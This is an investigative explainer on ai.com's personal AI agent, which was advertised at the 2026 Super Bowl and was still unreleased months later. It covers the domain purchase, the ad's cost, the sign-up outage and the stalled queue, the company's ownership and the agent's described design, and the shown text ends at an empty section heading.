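# The ai.com personal AI agent, advertised at the 2026 Super Bowl and unreleased eight months later

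## What ai.com promised and where it stands

ai.com is an artificial intelligence service whose chief executive, Kris Marszalek, also runs the cryptocurrency company Crypto.com. In February 2026, during the Super Bowl, the championship game of American football, the company advertised a personal AI agent: software that would do things for its user, such as sending messages and keeping a calendar in order, where a chatbot would only talk about them. On 30 September 2026 the cryptocurrency news site Cointelegraph reported a statement from a Crypto.com spokesperson that the company was still building ai.com in "stealth mode", the industry's phrase for developing a product without disclosing details or progress. The statement contained no launch date.

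"Stealth mode" is an odd description, since a company in stealth mode has usually not told anyone what it is making, and ai.com had advertised its agent to a Super Bowl audience. By September, the company had still not disclosed how much of the agent existed, whether anyone outside the company was using it, or what was delaying it.

### Agents, chatbots and AGI

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions itself. If a dentist's appointment clashes with a meeting, an agent with access to the user's calendar and email would find a free afternoon, write to the dentist, wait for an answer and move the appointment. A chatbot would only return text, perhaps a draft message to the dentist and some suggested days, and the user would still have to check the calendar, send the message, read the reply and change the calendar entry.

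Chatbots and agents both usually run on a large language model, an AI model trained on text that takes in instructions and produces the next words. A chatbot shows those words to the user, while an agent also uses some of them as commands ("list the free afternoons next week"), which ordinary software around the model executes. That software returns the result to the model as text, and the model produces another command. This repeats until the task is finished or the model produces a question for the user. A chatbot and an agent can therefore share the same model and differ mainly in which other systems the model is connected to and has permission to use. An agent's mistakes can also be more serious, because it may send a clumsy message to the dentist when a chatbot would only have shown the user a draft.

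ai.com describes its agent most plainly in its legal documents. The *User Terms and Conditions* (2026) for customers in the United States lists browsing the internet, executing commands, using email and calendars, and modifying files among the things the software might do autonomously. The company also disclosed that the output comes partly from large language models developed by other companies or communities. It did not name those models, and it disclaimed responsibility for what they produce. It advised users to always check output for accuracy before using it, with human review where appropriate. That advice is sensible for a chatbot but suits an agent poorly, since much of an agent's appeal is that nobody has to read every line before it acts.

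ai.com attached a far larger aim to this product. In its press release of 6 February, *ai.com Launches Autonomous AI Agents to Accelerate the Arrival of AGI* (2026), the company gave its mission as speeding up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that a person can. Definitions of AGI differ, and ai.com did not supply one, which makes it hard to tell what would count as success. The route it proposed was a network of agents that build missing abilities for themselves and pass them on to each other. Marszalek spoke of billions of them.

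The press release asserted that ai.com's network of agents would lead to AGI but didn't explain how. To the extent that the agents run on other developers' models, their general intelligence comes from those developers. The network could keep adding to the tasks that agents can do with their existing models. That might well make a useful product, but ai.com would still need to show how it leads to AGI.

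### From the announcement to October 2026

The dated record is short.

- 2025: Marszalek acquires the ai.com domain.
- 3 November 2025: Mentat Forge, Inc., the company that provides the service in the United States, applies for a US trademark on AI.COM.
- 6 February 2026: ai.com issues its press release and sets the official launch for two days later.
- 8 February 2026: the advertisement airs in the fourth quarter of the Super Bowl.
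- 30 September 2026: Cointelegraph reports the "stealth mode" statement.
- 14 October 2026: ai.com's home page still carries the label "BETA" and an invitation to claim a username.

Mentat Forge applied for the trademark three months before the Super Bowl broadcast, so the idea for the agent predates 2026. According to GleanMark's *AI.COM Trademark*, a third-party copy of the official record, the application covers calendar software, virtual assistants and the hosting of autonomous software agents, along with many financial services, from mortgages to pension advice. The application does not show how much software existed by then, because US law lets a company apply for a trademark before it has anything to sell. On 18 March 2026, the trademark office issued a preliminary refusal. It objected to vague descriptions of the goods and asked for a disclaimer, in which an applicant gives up any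 exclusive claim to a descriptive part of a mark. Neither point concerns whether the agent works. The application was still pending in May.

In its February press release, ai.com said that anyone "can now generate" an agent that acts on the user's behalf, and that users "will soon be able to" use it for tasks such as trading stocks and organising their days. It also said that people choose one handle (a reserved username) for themselves and another for the agent, then generate the agent "immediately", all in 60 seconds. A careful reader might have suspected that people could create an agent right away but would have to wait, with no date given, for it to do useful work.

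The television advertisement gave less detail. It told viewers to visit the site and create a handle, and the site crashed under the traffic, Tom's Hardware reported in *AI.com's $85 million Super Bowl ad campaign falls foul*. On 7 August, six months after the press release, that release was still the only item on the company's news page.

By mid-October the home page, *AI Agents That Can Do Anything You Can* (2026), had little more than the mission statement, a start button and the invitation to claim a username. Its text included no price or release date. The company was bolder in the description it supplies to search engines, where it wrote in the present tense that ai.com "lets you create an agent with its own computer".

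The "BETA" label is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement. A beta is usually a nearly finished version that outsiders are testing, while a product in stealth mode is one that outsiders know little about. Both could be accurate if a small group were testing the agent confidentially. The label might also refer only to the sign-up site, or be left over from February. The home page has no explanation of what is in beta.

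The label may still matter to users. Under the US *User Terms and Conditions*, ai.com can change or withdraw any feature labeled beta at any time, and its liability for such a feature is limited to $50. For the rest of the service, the limit is the greater of $100 and what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. It is unclear from the terms whether the label at the top of the home page makes the entire service a beta feature.

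As of early December 2026, no launch, closure or sale of ai.com has come to light. The latest evidence of the venture's condition is its October home page, so any claim about the seven weeks since then is inferred from the lack of news. A public launch would be hard to miss, since the company would want to tell the people who had reserved handles. But a decision to stop work could go unnoticed for months, and from outside it would look much like stealth mode.

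The September statement is slender evidence, because it comes from one outlet's reporting and the spokesperson represented Crypto.com, not ai.com. Two weeks later, the ai.com home page still had no information about the state of development. There is still little reason to doubt that the product remained unreleased, since a press office has little to gain from inventing a delay and the home page was still collecting usernames. The claim that work continued is weaker. The company's word is the only evidence for it, and the company would have had an obvious reason to give the same answer if progress had been slow or had stalled.

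### Who is behind it

It is unclear who owns ai.com. In the press release, the company described itself as a new platform founded by Marszalek and said he would be chief executive of both ai.com and Crypto.com. Cointelegraph described ai.com as a business line of Crypto.com. The marketing trade publication afaqs! reported in *AI.com launches with Super Bowl ad, signals push to mainstream AI agents* that Marszalek owns the site himself.

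These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because news stories tend to conflate founding a company, managing it, owning its web address and holding its shares. The company's own announcement clearly documents Marszalek's role as founder and chief executive. ai.com has published nothing about the shareholding.

Customers contract with a Mentat Forge company, not with Marszalek or Crypto.com. The US version of the *User Terms and Conditions* (2026), dated 5 February, names the provider as Mentat Forge, Inc., a Nevada corporation. The international version, dated 6 February, names Mentat Forge Research Pte. Ltd., a Singapore corporation. The two versions are nearly identical except in how they handle disputes. American customers agree to arbitration under Delaware law, with a right to opt out within 30 days, and everyone else agrees to arbitration in Singapore under Singapore law. Both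 versions define "ai.com" as the Mentat Forge company "together with its affiliates", but neither lists those affiliates or mentions Crypto.com. The *U.S. Privacy Notice* (2026) follows the same pattern.

The one documentary trace of a connection between Mentat Forge, Inc. and Crypto.com is a shared address. Mentat Forge receives legal notices at 110 N College Avenue, Suite 500, in Tyler, Texas. Foris Holdings US, Inc., Crypto.com's American holding company, gave the same street address and suite in its *Application to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), a request to a federal banking regulator for permission to open a trust bank. Crypto.com's political action committee also listed the address for Foris Dax, Inc., which does business as Crypto.com, in a *Statement of Organization* (2026) filed with the Federal Election Commission on 27 February.

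The American provider of ai.com and two of Crypto.com's American companies use the same suite in a small Texas city, which is probably not a coincidence. The shared address would fit about equally well whether Crypto.com owned Mentat Forge or Marszalek owned it separately and had the two businesses share an office or an administrative service. A Crypto.com spokesperson also answered for ai.com in September, which suggests that the two businesses work closely together, but one would expect that of companies with the same chief executive, whoever owns the shares.

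Who owns ai.com affects how to judge the delay. If it is a division of Crypto.com, the company would have to divide money and engineers between the agent and an established business that, by its own count, has more than 150 million retail users. It could also postpone the agent for a long time without much harm to itself. If Marszalek owns ai.com separately, the venture depends on money from him or outside investors, and it has no other known product to bring in revenue in the meantime.

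In both cases, people who have reserved a handle have an agreement with a Mentat Forge company. In the international terms, that company reserved the right to discontinue the service for any reason without liability. Under both versions of the terms, it may also transfer the agreement to an affiliate or successor without notice, so a different company could take over a user's account before the user hears about it.

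## The domain purchase and the advertisement

Marszalek bought the domain ai.com in April 2025, about ten months before the public learned what he wanted it for. He reportedly paid $70 million, far more than the Super Bowl advertisement probably cost.

Only 676 two-letter names are possible under .com, and "AI" is also the everyday abbreviation for artificial intelligence. The buyer paid the $70 million to the previous holder for the name. Keeping a domain requires only a small yearly fee to a registrar, a company that manages registrations.

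### The domain before Marszalek

The domain ai.com was registered in 1993. MattTheOne, a user of the domain traders' forum NamePros, gave the date as 4 May in a timeline of the domain's owners. The exact day is less certain because the forum has since closed that account.

Archived web pages provide firmer evidence for the years that followed. According to SAYS's *IT Experts Cast Doubt On Malaysian’s Claim Of Buying AI Dot Com*, they suggest that Advanced Instruments Corporation, a Colorado company whose first two initials match the domain, owned ai.com from the mid-1990s to the early 2000s. The next owner, according to MattTheOne, was Future Media Architects, a Kuwaiti-owned company that collected more than 120,000 domains.

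Future Media Architects sold ai.com in September 2021. The domain blogger Elliot Silver noticed that the name had moved to a new registrar and asked the brokerage Saw.com, which confirmed a sale to someone "in the NFT space" (*AI.com Sold via Saw.com*). NFTs are tradable digital tokens, which were booming at the time. Silver understood that the asking price was $11 million, but the brokerage kept the final price private. MattTheOne wrote that the buyer paid about $11 million, but that figure may just be the asking price.

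A more colourful version of this history spread internationally in February 2026. Arsyan Ismail, the Malaysian technology entrepreneur who sold the domain to Marszalek, told SAYS that he had bought it with a credit card in 1993, when he would have been a child. According to news reports, he turned $100 into $70 million.

The story's dates conflict with the evidence. Network Solutions, which then handled .com registrations, began charging for them only in 1995, and the archived pages show a different owner. Domain Name Wire (2026) also rejected the story, citing the widely reported sale in 2021. Colin Charles, a software developer whom SAYS consulted, thought Ismail had probably acquired the name that year.

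If Ismail did pay around $11 million, the domain's dollar price rose about sixfold in three and a half years. His real gain is harder to work out because, as Domain Name Wire pointed out, he bought and sold in cryptocurrency. The coins he spent in 2021 might have risen in value had he kept them.

In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the letters "AI" became far more valuable for marketing. The domain's owner built nothing on it but kept it in the news by redirecting it to other companies' sites. In February 2023 it began redirecting to ChatGPT, and *AI.com Now Forwarding to ChatGPT Website* raised the possibility that OpenAI had bought the name. Later that year it redirected to the site of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and The Decoder's *Did Elon Musk outbid OpenAI in the great AI.com domain showdown?* suggested that the owner had sold the redirect to each company in turn. That is possible,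 but the redirects are not evidence that either company paid, because a domain's owner can point it at any website without permission.

### The $70 million sale

The Financial Times revealed on 6 February 2026, two days before the Super Bowl, that Marszalek had bought ai.com for $70 million. Kirui (2026), in *$70M for AI.com Domain*, relayed the newspaper's report that he had paid entirely in cryptocurrency. According to Ron Jackson, in *AI.com Sold for $70 Million in Biggest Domain Name Sale Ever Recorded*, the domain trade had known since the previous spring that somebody had bought the name, and most experts assumed a record price. Strategic Revenue's *AI.com and the $70 Million Domain Name Sale That Redefines the Market* gives the 2025 asking price as $100 million, citing the technology publication The Information.

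The $70 million figure comes from people who took part in the deal. Silver's *AI.com Acquired by Crypto.com Founder for $70 Million* reports that Larry Fischer, the seller's broker, disclosed the price and that Marszalek disclosed he was the buyer. Fischer's company earns its money from expensive domains, so it benefits from a famous sale. But giving a false figure would have been risky, because the buyer, the seller and a second broker all knew the real one. The figure is probably about right, though the payment was in cryptocurrency, and its dollar value depends on the conversion date.

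Fischer's announcement, *GetYourDomain.com Brokers the $70 Million Sale of AI.com* (2026), named Marszalek as the buyer, whereas Jackson wrote that "the owners of Crypto.com" had bought the name. This is only slight evidence that ai.com is Marszalek's own venture and not a division of Crypto.com, since a broker's press release would be unlikely to mention a holding company even if one were the buyer.

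The announcement called the sale the largest domain transaction ever completed, at more than double the $30 million paid for Voice.com in 2019. TechSpot's *At $70 million, AI.com is now the most expensive domain name* gave the earlier record as $49.7 million for CarInsurance.com, followed by $35 million for VacationRentals.com. The two rankings differ because the buyers of CarInsurance.com and VacationRentals.com also acquired working websites. Ai.com sold for more than any of these, but it seems to have lost the record in September 2026, when Shopify reportedly paid $99 million for shop.com.

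Marszalek's own history probably explains the high price of ai.com better than the domain's uniqueness does. He bought the name Crypto.com for $12 million in 2018, according to IBTimes UK, and built one of the largest cryptocurrency platforms under it. The name may not have caused much of that growth, but it is easy to see why he would try the same thing again. Fischer told the Financial Times that for assets like ai.com "there are no substitutes", but that is true of every domain, so it cannot justify one price over another.

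### What viewers saw

The advertisement opened with two meteors flying around each other in space. They collided to form the ai.com logo, and the words "AGI is coming. Get your @handle now." appeared, followed by the sample handles @mark, @sam and @elon. This description comes from *The Frontier Myth in Motion* (2026), a review in Caltech's student newspaper, The California Tech. The handles match the first names of Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies all build AI models.

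The sample handles gave viewers a reason to hurry, because only one person can have @mark and common first names are taken quickly on popular services. But the advertisement gave almost no reason to want a handle. It had no product demonstration or list of features, as IBTimes UK noted, and it didn't explain "AGI" to a football audience. The California Tech's reviewer wondered whether the two meteors stood for a user and a personal agent, a guess that only someone who already knew about the agent could have made.

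A student panel at Northwestern University's business school gave ai.com's advertisement an F. The only other F went to an advertisement from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Kellogg School of Management's *2026 Kellogg Super Bowl Ad Review Results* (2026) described ai.com's advertisement as "just a call to register a name", with no clear reason to register. The panel's top choice was a Google advertisement that showed what its Gemini assistant could do for somebody moving house. Tim Calkins, the marketing professor who helps run the review, said in *Google Reclaims No. 1 Spot* (2026) that viewers of ai.com's advertisement "were still left wondering what the product was".

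The advertisement did not show an agent, but this alone does not establish that ai.com lacked one. Companies with finished products also run mysterious advertisements. In 2022 Coinbase, which had a working app, ran a Super Bowl advertisement that showed a QR code bouncing around a black screen for a minute.

### How much the advertisement cost

Tom's Hardware reported that the advertisement allegedly cost $15 million. Its article included a joke posted on X the day after the game that listed $70 million for the domain and $15 million for a one-minute advertisement.

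The advertisement ran for 30 seconds. IBTimes UK embedded a recording of that length from ai.com's YouTube channel. The recording might be a shortened version, but EDO, a company that measures responses to television advertising, also lists the broadcast at 30 seconds in its ranking *Ai.com, Universal Pictures, and Lay’s Win Most Engaging Super Bowl LX Ads* (2026). The ranking lists other advertisements at 60 and 90 seconds, so 30 was not a default value.

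NBC, which broadcast the game, charged an average of $8 million for 30 seconds and more than $10 million for a few slots, according to *The ‘Kardashian Kurse’ and a Jurassic Park reunion* (Anderson, 2026). Those prices could lead to a figure near $15 million in at least two ways.

One way to arrive at $15 million is to take the joke literally and price a minute of airtime as two 30-second units at $7.5 million each. But ai.com's advertisement was 30 seconds long, and NBC's average price per unit was above $7.5 million.

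The other estimate starts from a single $8 million unit and adds the costs of required advertising on other programmes and of production. According to *Economics of a Super Bowl Ad*, an essay that draws on a cost breakdown by the chief executive of Ro, another 2026 advertiser, advertisers generally had to spend an equal amount on NBC's other programmes, namely the Winter Olympics and the NBA All-Star Game. That brings the cost to $16 million, and production at $1 million to $4 million raises it to between $17 million and $20 million. The essay gives a range of $16 million to $23 million, which allows for celebrity fees, but the ai.com advertisement was about meteors and presumably had none.

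Neither calculation confirms the $15 million figure. The first assumes the wrong advertisement length, and the second gives a higher total and depends on contract terms that ai.com has not disclosed. A $10 million slot plus expensive production could also total $15 million, but this mainly shows how easily different assumptions can produce that figure. The safest estimate is about $8 million for the slot and perhaps twice that or more for the whole commitment.

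It is also unclear when ai.com bought its advertising slot. NBC sold out its Super Bowl slots in September 2025, two months before Mentat Forge applied for the ai.com trademark. Either ai.com had booked its slot by September, five months before the game, or it took one over later, possibly at a different price.

The domain cost $70 million, and the two purchases together cost between $78 million and $90 million, none of which paid for building the agent. The domain accounts for most of the total, whichever estimate of the advertisement's cost is right.

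Unlike the airtime, the domain can be resold. Fortune (2024) reported that the entrepreneur Dharmesh Shah bought Chat.com for $15.5 million and sold it to OpenAI within months. If ai.com never releases an agent, Marszalek might still recover much of his largest known expense, though very few buyers could pay around $70 million and finding one might take a long time.

### Who watched and how they responded

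An average of 125.6 million people watched the game, according to Nielsen's *Super Bowl LX Final Viewership Rises to 125.6 Million Viewers* (2026). Nielsen first estimated 124.9 million, then corrected the figure because one of its data providers had failed to collect data properly that night. Some coverage gives 127.7 million, which is the audience for the 2025 game.

The average covers the whole broadcast, so it is only a rough guide to how many people saw ai.com's advertisement. Nielsen (2026) placed the peak of 137.8 million viewers in the second quarter, before the advertisement aired in the fourth.

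EDO found that the advertisement produced 9.1 times as much engagement as the median one, the highest result of the night. A trailer for the film *Minions & Monsters* was close behind at 9.09 times.

EDO measures the extra online activity around a brand immediately after its advertisement airs, such as website visits and searches for the brand's name. Marketing Dive also lists app downloads. The published score is the ratio of an advertisement's result to the median, so it does not measure how many people visited ai.com, reserved a handle or came back the next day.

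EDO's measure also favors an advertisement like this one. Viewers of a beer commercial already know what beer is, but ai.com's viewers had to visit the site or search for the name to find out what the company did. The site's failure may even have raised the score, if people searched again when the page would not load. The result is good evidence that the advertisement made people curious, but not that anyone used an agent. EDO's first place is also compatible with the Kellogg panel's F, since viewers puzzled by an advertisement have a reason to look it up.

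Curiosity after a Super Bowl advertisement also tends to fade quickly. *Economics of a Super Bowl Ad* cites an analysis by the web-traffic company Similarweb in which advertisers' traffic rose by only about 1% on average over the 28 days after the game. That figure doesn't apply directly to ai.com, which was a new brand with little traffic, while most Super Bowl advertisers already have plenty. But it is a reason not to infer lasting interest from a surge that EDO measured over minutes.

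Competition may have weakened the effect further. The essay describes research by the economists Wesley Hartmann and Daniel Klapper, who compared sales across 55 American media markets over six Super Bowls. Advertising was very profitable for Budweiser, but when two brands in the same category both advertised, their gains cancelled out. AI was a crowded category in 2026, with 15 of the 66 advertisements promoting it, according to figures from the measurement firm iSpot reported in Coral Cripps's *AI.com Overwhelms Its Own Website After a Fourth-Quarter Big Game Ad*. Beer and soft drinks are familiar products that people buy every week, though, so the finding may not apply to an unfamiliar service.

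### Crypto.com's earlier campaigns

Marszalek had advertised on this scale before. In October 2021 Crypto.com released a commercial in which the actor Matt Damon walked through a gallery of explorers and inventors and told viewers that fortune favours the brave. *Matt ‘Fortune Favors the Brave’ Damon Is Back for More Crypto Fun* (Torpey, 2026) gives this date, although many people remember the commercial as a Super Bowl advertisement and IBTimes UK described it as one. Crypto.com's advertisement at the February 2022 Super Bowl starred the basketball player LeBron James.

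In November 2021, the company agreed to pay a reported $700 million over 20 years to put its name on the Los Angeles arena then called the Staples Center. At $35 million a year, two years of that deal cost about as much as the ai.com domain.

The 2022 Super Bowl became known as the "Crypto Bowl". Crypto.com, Coinbase, eToro and FTX spent a combined $54 million on it, according to *Economics of a Super Bowl Ad*, and FTX was bankrupt within nine months. Bitcoin fell from around $43,000 to $17,700 by June, and Crypto.com began cutting staff. IBTimes UK described the same pattern in 2026, with an expensive domain and a Super Bowl advertisement during another fall in cryptocurrency prices.

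The comparison holds for Marszalek's taste in marketing, and Crypto.com did survive the crash. But in 2022 Crypto.com was advertising an existing exchange, where viewers could open an account and buy cryptocurrency that night, while ai.com's advertisement offered them a username.

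## Sign-up, the outage and the queue

A viewer who wanted one of those usernames had to sign in with a Google account, choose two names, enter credit card details and then wait for an agent. Many people could not finish signing up on the night of the game because the site stopped working within minutes of the advertisement.

### From the home page to the waiting message

Sign-up begins on the home page, where the "start" and "join now" buttons lead to the same place. At launch, the only way to continue was a button labelled "Continue with Google". The visitor then chose the two handles. ai.com presents the personal handle as a web address, ai.com/username, but has not explained what it will lead to. The addresses may be meant for profile pages, since the company's February press release listed social networks for people and agents among the products it was exploring.

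Next came the credit card, and after it a notice that the agent was in a queue. The press release had mentioned neither step.

By 10 February the site was working again, but people could still only reserve handles, according to *ai.com Super Bowl ad sparks traffic surge and backlash* (2026), a news report that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted. The report quotes Jamey Tucker, a consumer technology reporter, who told WRDW television viewers that ai.com was "more of a promise than a product".

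### How signing in through Google works

Google sign-in uses OAuth, a standard that lets a person log in to one company's site with an account at another, without sharing the password. Pressing the button sends the browser to a page on Google's site, along with an identifier for ai.com and a list of the data ai.com requests. The person logs in there and agrees to share the information. Google then sends the browser back to ai.com with a short-lived code.

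ai.com's server passes that code to Google together with a secret key, and Google returns a token, a string of characters that lets ai.com confirm who the person is and read whatever data they agreed to share. The extra exchange is a safeguard. The code passes through the person's browser, where malicious software might copy it, but a thief could not turn it into a token without the secret key.

All this normally takes a few seconds, but Google restricts how many new people an app can sign in. Google's *OAuth Application Rate Limits* describes a cap on the total number of new users for each app that Google has not verified. It also describes a limit on how quickly an app can gain new users, which applies even to verified apps that request user data. Google sets this second limit for each app based on the app's history, the developer's reputation and the riskiness of the data requested.

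ai.com was a new service with little history. The riskiness of its requests is harder to judge. An app that wants only a name and an email address poses little danger, while one that wants to read and send email poses a lot. ai.com's agent would eventually need access to email, but it is unclear whether the site asked for it at sign-up.

Developers can apply for a higher limit. When Google announced the restrictions in *New OAuth protections to reduce risk from malicious apps* (2018), it gave "a high profile launch" as its example of a reason to act early. Google tells developers to expect a response in five business days, so ai.com would have had to apply by about 30 January to count on an answer before the game.

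An app that exceeds the limit stays online, but people trying to join it get a 403 error page from Google. A user of rclone, a file-copying program, pasted the page's text into a forum post, *Google Cloud Sign-in Limit Rate*. The app had "reached its sign-in rate limit for now", and Google advised the user to try again later or ask the developer to get the limit raised.

### The outage

Tom's Hardware reported that on the night of the game, some people could not reach ai.com and others got stuck in failed sign-up loops. Users also complained of endless loading screens and 504 gateway timeout errors. Marszalek wrote on X that the company had "prepared for scale, but not for THIS". He later wrote that the site was "hitting Google rate limits (which are at their absolute global maximum)".

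*Super Bowl LX Internet Traffic Report* (Tomé and Belson, 2026) provides independent evidence of the surge. It measured how often devices looked up advertisers' web addresses through a service run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Lookups for ai.com rose to more than 50,000% above their usual level. The next-largest rise was 3,100%, for the religious campaign He Gets Us.

These percentages can't be converted into a number of visitors. ai.com was a new service, so its lookups started from a low base, which makes any percentage increase look larger. People who kept reloading a broken page may also have added to the lookups. The result is consistent with EDO's ranking. Tomé and Belson did not examine why the site failed.

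Tom's Hardware found Marszalek's explanation plausible because the site relied entirely on Google to sign people in. The explanation accounts well for the failed sign-up loops, since Google's limit restricts new users and nearly every visitor that night was one.

Google's limit on new users accounts less well for the other errors. A 504 error appears when one server waits too long for a response from another. An app that exceeds Google's limit should instead produce a 403 error, on a page that names the problem. Opening the home page also shouldn't require signing in to Google, so the limit would not by itself make the site unreachable.

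Marszalek could still be right. If ai.com's servers kept waiting for Google or kept retrying, unfinished sign-ins could have piled up until the servers had no capacity left, even for people who only wanted to see the home page. In that case, Google's limit would have started the trouble and ai.com's own software would have made it worse. But a simple shortage of servers at ai.com would cause the same timeouts, even if Google's limit played no part. The joke on X about the cost of the launch was based on that explanation, with the punchline that ai.com had forgotten to turn on autoscaling, the automatic addition of servers as traffic grows.

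Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened. Marszalek did not specify which limit he meant, and Google also rents out servers, which have their own quotas. His "absolute global maximum" is also hard to check, because Google's documentation describes a limit that varies by app and mentions no overall ceiling. Google lets developers see how fast their app is gaining users, so ai.com could support its explanation by publishing the figures for that night, but none have appeared.

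Even if the explanation is correct, it is only a partial defence. A company that knows its limit is already at the maximum can work out before the game how many people it can sign in each minute. Tom's Hardware thought it arguably inexcusable that a launch on this scale had "zero redundancy". A second sign-in method would have kept some registrations going, and the site could have collected email addresses and invited people back later.

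Email can become a bottleneck too. In another ad that night, the software company Salesforce and the YouTuber MrBeast offered viewers $1 million for solving a puzzle. According to Salesforce's *MrBeast executes a $1M puzzle challenge with humans and agents together*, the team spent six weeks building a platform for up to 10 million registrations and 1.5 million simultaneous users. Many participants still had to wait for their registration emails. Government Technology's *Did Super Bowl ads cause tech glitches for their advertisers?* quotes Salesforce as blaming the delay on an "overwhelming response". A late email is a much smaller failure than an unreachable site, but if Salesforce struggled with the traffic, a new company could have had problems even with a fallback in place.

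### Why the site asked for a credit card

ai.com soon restored its service, and visitors who got through then met the request for a credit card. A spokesperson said that the card proved a user was human and helped prevent abuse.

That is a reasonable aim when the names are free, because without a check anybody could write a program to reserve thousands of common names and try to sell them later. Requiring a Google account offers some protection, but people can buy those accounts in bulk, and credit cards are harder to collect in quantity. A site can test a card without taking money by asking the bank to approve a zero or very small payment and then cancelling it. This fits the reports of no charge, or a small temporary one, from some commenters in *AI.com sold for $70 million. Then Reddit chimed in*, a summary of an online discussion by the domain seller EuroDNS.

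Others in that discussion distrusted the request, especially because the site had so little information about the product. *The AI Championship* (2026), a newsletter's review of the Super Bowl's AI advertisements, called such checks "fairly standard in techie circles" but doubted that many ordinary consumers would hand over card details to register a handle with no clear use. The check also excluded people without a card, although the service is open to users as young as 16.

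*AI.com ~ Have you reserved your handle yet?* (2026), a post in an online business community, gives a second account of what the card was for. It reports that the site said the card was for upgrading to paid agent options later. This is believable because ai.com had announced paid subscription tiers in its press release, but it rests on one user's description.

The same card could serve both purposes, screening out bots at sign-up and paying for a subscription later. ai.com could discard the card details after the bot check, but to charge for upgrades later it would have to keep them or ask for them again. If the post is accurate, people were giving ai.com a way to bill them for a product that had no release date.

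The company could have sent a code to each person's phone and waited to ask for a card until the agent was ready, which would have removed the critics' objection. This would have let in more abuse, since phone numbers are probably easier than cards to obtain for someone determined to hoard usernames, but the worst result would have been the loss of some usernames.

### The 48-hour promise and the queue

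In February Marszalek promised a rollout "within 48 hours". In late September, people who had signed up still saw a message saying that agent generation was queued because of high demand.

High demand clearly caused trouble on the night of the game, but a backlog of sign-ins doesn't last for months. Suppose, for illustration, that 125,000 people, about one in a thousand of the game's average audience, visit the site in the five minutes after the advertisement. If the site can sign in 100 people a second, 30,000 get through in those five minutes and 95,000 are left waiting. If nobody else arrives and nobody gives up, the site clears the backlog in another 950 seconds, or about 16 minutes.

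The true number of visitors could have been much higher. But even if 10 million people, the number Salesforce planned for, had tried to sign in, a site handling 100 a second would have finished in about 28 hours, within Marszalek's 48. The sign-ins would have lasted until late September only if the site had processed just one person every two seconds. The people who saw the queue message had already signed in, so Google's limit on new users could not have been delaying their agents.

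A queue for agents could reasonably last longer than a queue to sign in, because signing in uses a server only briefly, while an agent "with its own computer", as ai.com describes it, needs computing power for as long as it runs. If most users pay nothing, the running costs alone might be reason enough for a company to hand out agents slowly.

Even a slow rollout would have given some people an agent. At one agent a minute, ai.com would have created more than 330,000 by late September, and some of those users would have posted screenshots, reviews or complaints. But no public account from anyone with a working ai.com agent has appeared. Most likely, the queue was not moving, or was moving so slowly that hardly anyone reached the front. An unfinished product would explain that better than too many customers would.

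The wording of the message would be accurate even if ai.com had no agents to give out, because any number of requests would then exceed the supply. But someone reading "high demand" would naturally assume that the agent existed and that other customers were ahead of them.

Marszalek may have been promising only that the first few agents would go out within two days, since companies often begin a rollout with a small group. He may also have believed, wrongly, that the product was nearly ready. Either way, people who had just entered a credit card would probably have expected to get an agent that week.

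### Early access and the number of reservations

Tucker told WRDW's audience that there was "no finished product most people can actually use today", which doesn't rule out some early users. ai.com could have given agents to employees or to a few outside testers who agreed not to discuss them. Such a test might leave no public trace, so the lack of reports from users is strong evidence against a wide rollout but only weak evidence against a small private one.

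ai.com has not published a count of reservations either. Tom's Hardware and MEXC both referred to millions of visitors, but neither cited a measurement. Many of those visitors would have met an error page, and an unknown share would have left when the site asked for a card.

Any count of handles that ai.com publishes will overstate the number of people, because each person reserves two. A million handles would mean only about 500,000 people. Outsiders also can't learn much about the number of sign-ups by checking which names are taken. In the community post, one person reported that their first name was already taken, but another user might have claimed it, or ai.com might have held back common names for itself.

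## How the promised agent was meant to work

ai.com had described its agent only in a press release, a home page, its legal documents and some remarks by Marszalek. In March, analysts at S&P Global (2026) wrote that little was known about the platform beyond the company's own claims and who had bought the domain. The company's descriptions still give a rough outline of the design, much of which resembles OpenClaw, a free personal AI agent program that had gone viral in January.

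### The promised abilities

In its press release, ai.com wrote in the present tense that the agent organises work, sends messages, carries out actions across apps and builds projects. The company said users would "soon" be able to have it trade stocks, automate workflows, run daily tasks from their calendar and update an online dating profile.

The two lists overlap so much that it is hard to tell what ai.com was holding back. Organising work usually involves a calendar, and an agent that can carry out actions across apps can already do most of what automating a workflow requires. Perhaps the first list described the kind of software the agent was, and the second gave examples of how customers would use it.

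ai.com named more connections in its *User Terms and Conditions*, including contacts, shopping accounts, financial accounts and travel services. But some of the conditions fit the advertised product badly. The terms ban commercial use, although the press release put organising work first among the agent's abilities. They also require users to have written consent from every identifiable person in the material they provide. If an inbox counts as such material, a user would need a signed note from everyone who had ever emailed them. The clause makes more sense for a chatbot, where people choose what to paste in, and ai.com may simply have adapted a chatbot's terms.

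### The parts of the design

On its home page, ai.com offers each user an agent "with its own computer" that can use any application. The computer is almost certainly a virtual machine, a simulated computer on a provider's server. The *U.S. Privacy Notice* fits that reading, since it promises to erase a user's "dedicated infrastructure" when the account closes. It also mentions a "sandbox", a closed-off environment that keeps one user's agent away from another's data. According to the press release, each user's data has its own encryption keys, and users set limits on what their agents can do.

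Encryption of this kind protects stored files, but the model can only process readable text. If another company ran the model, some of a user's data would have to leave the sandbox. ai.com has not said whether that would happen. Its terms mention models from a "community of developers", which could mean freely downloadable models that ai.com runs on its own servers.

In an interview with the technology talk show TBPN shortly after the Super Bowl, Marszalek said he thought users would not care which model ran in the background as long as the job got done and their data was safe. Asked whether ai.com would train its own model, he left the possibility open but said he was more focused on reaching a large scale first.

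Marszalek said he bought the Super Bowl slot in May 2025, when he had "just the domain and idea", and that work on the product began around the middle of the year. He said the product "just didn't click" until Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5, after which it worked much better. That release was in late November, so the version he liked was less than three months old when the advertisement aired. He said he decided to go ahead with the advertisement only a couple of weeks before the game.

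This is Marszalek's own account, but it is easier to believe because it isn't especially flattering. It also suggests that the agent's quality depended heavily on a model that any competitor could use.

The remaining parts are add-on skills and a marketplace where other developers could offer them. ai.com accepts no responsibility for those developers' skills, and a customer with a complaint would have to take it to the developer.

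ai.com calls all this a "decentralized network", which is a strange name for agents that live on computers supplied, and eventually erased, by one company. The agents might exchange skills directly with each other, but ai.com has not described any such system. OpenClaw, which people install on their own machines, has a better claim to the word.

### One task, step by step

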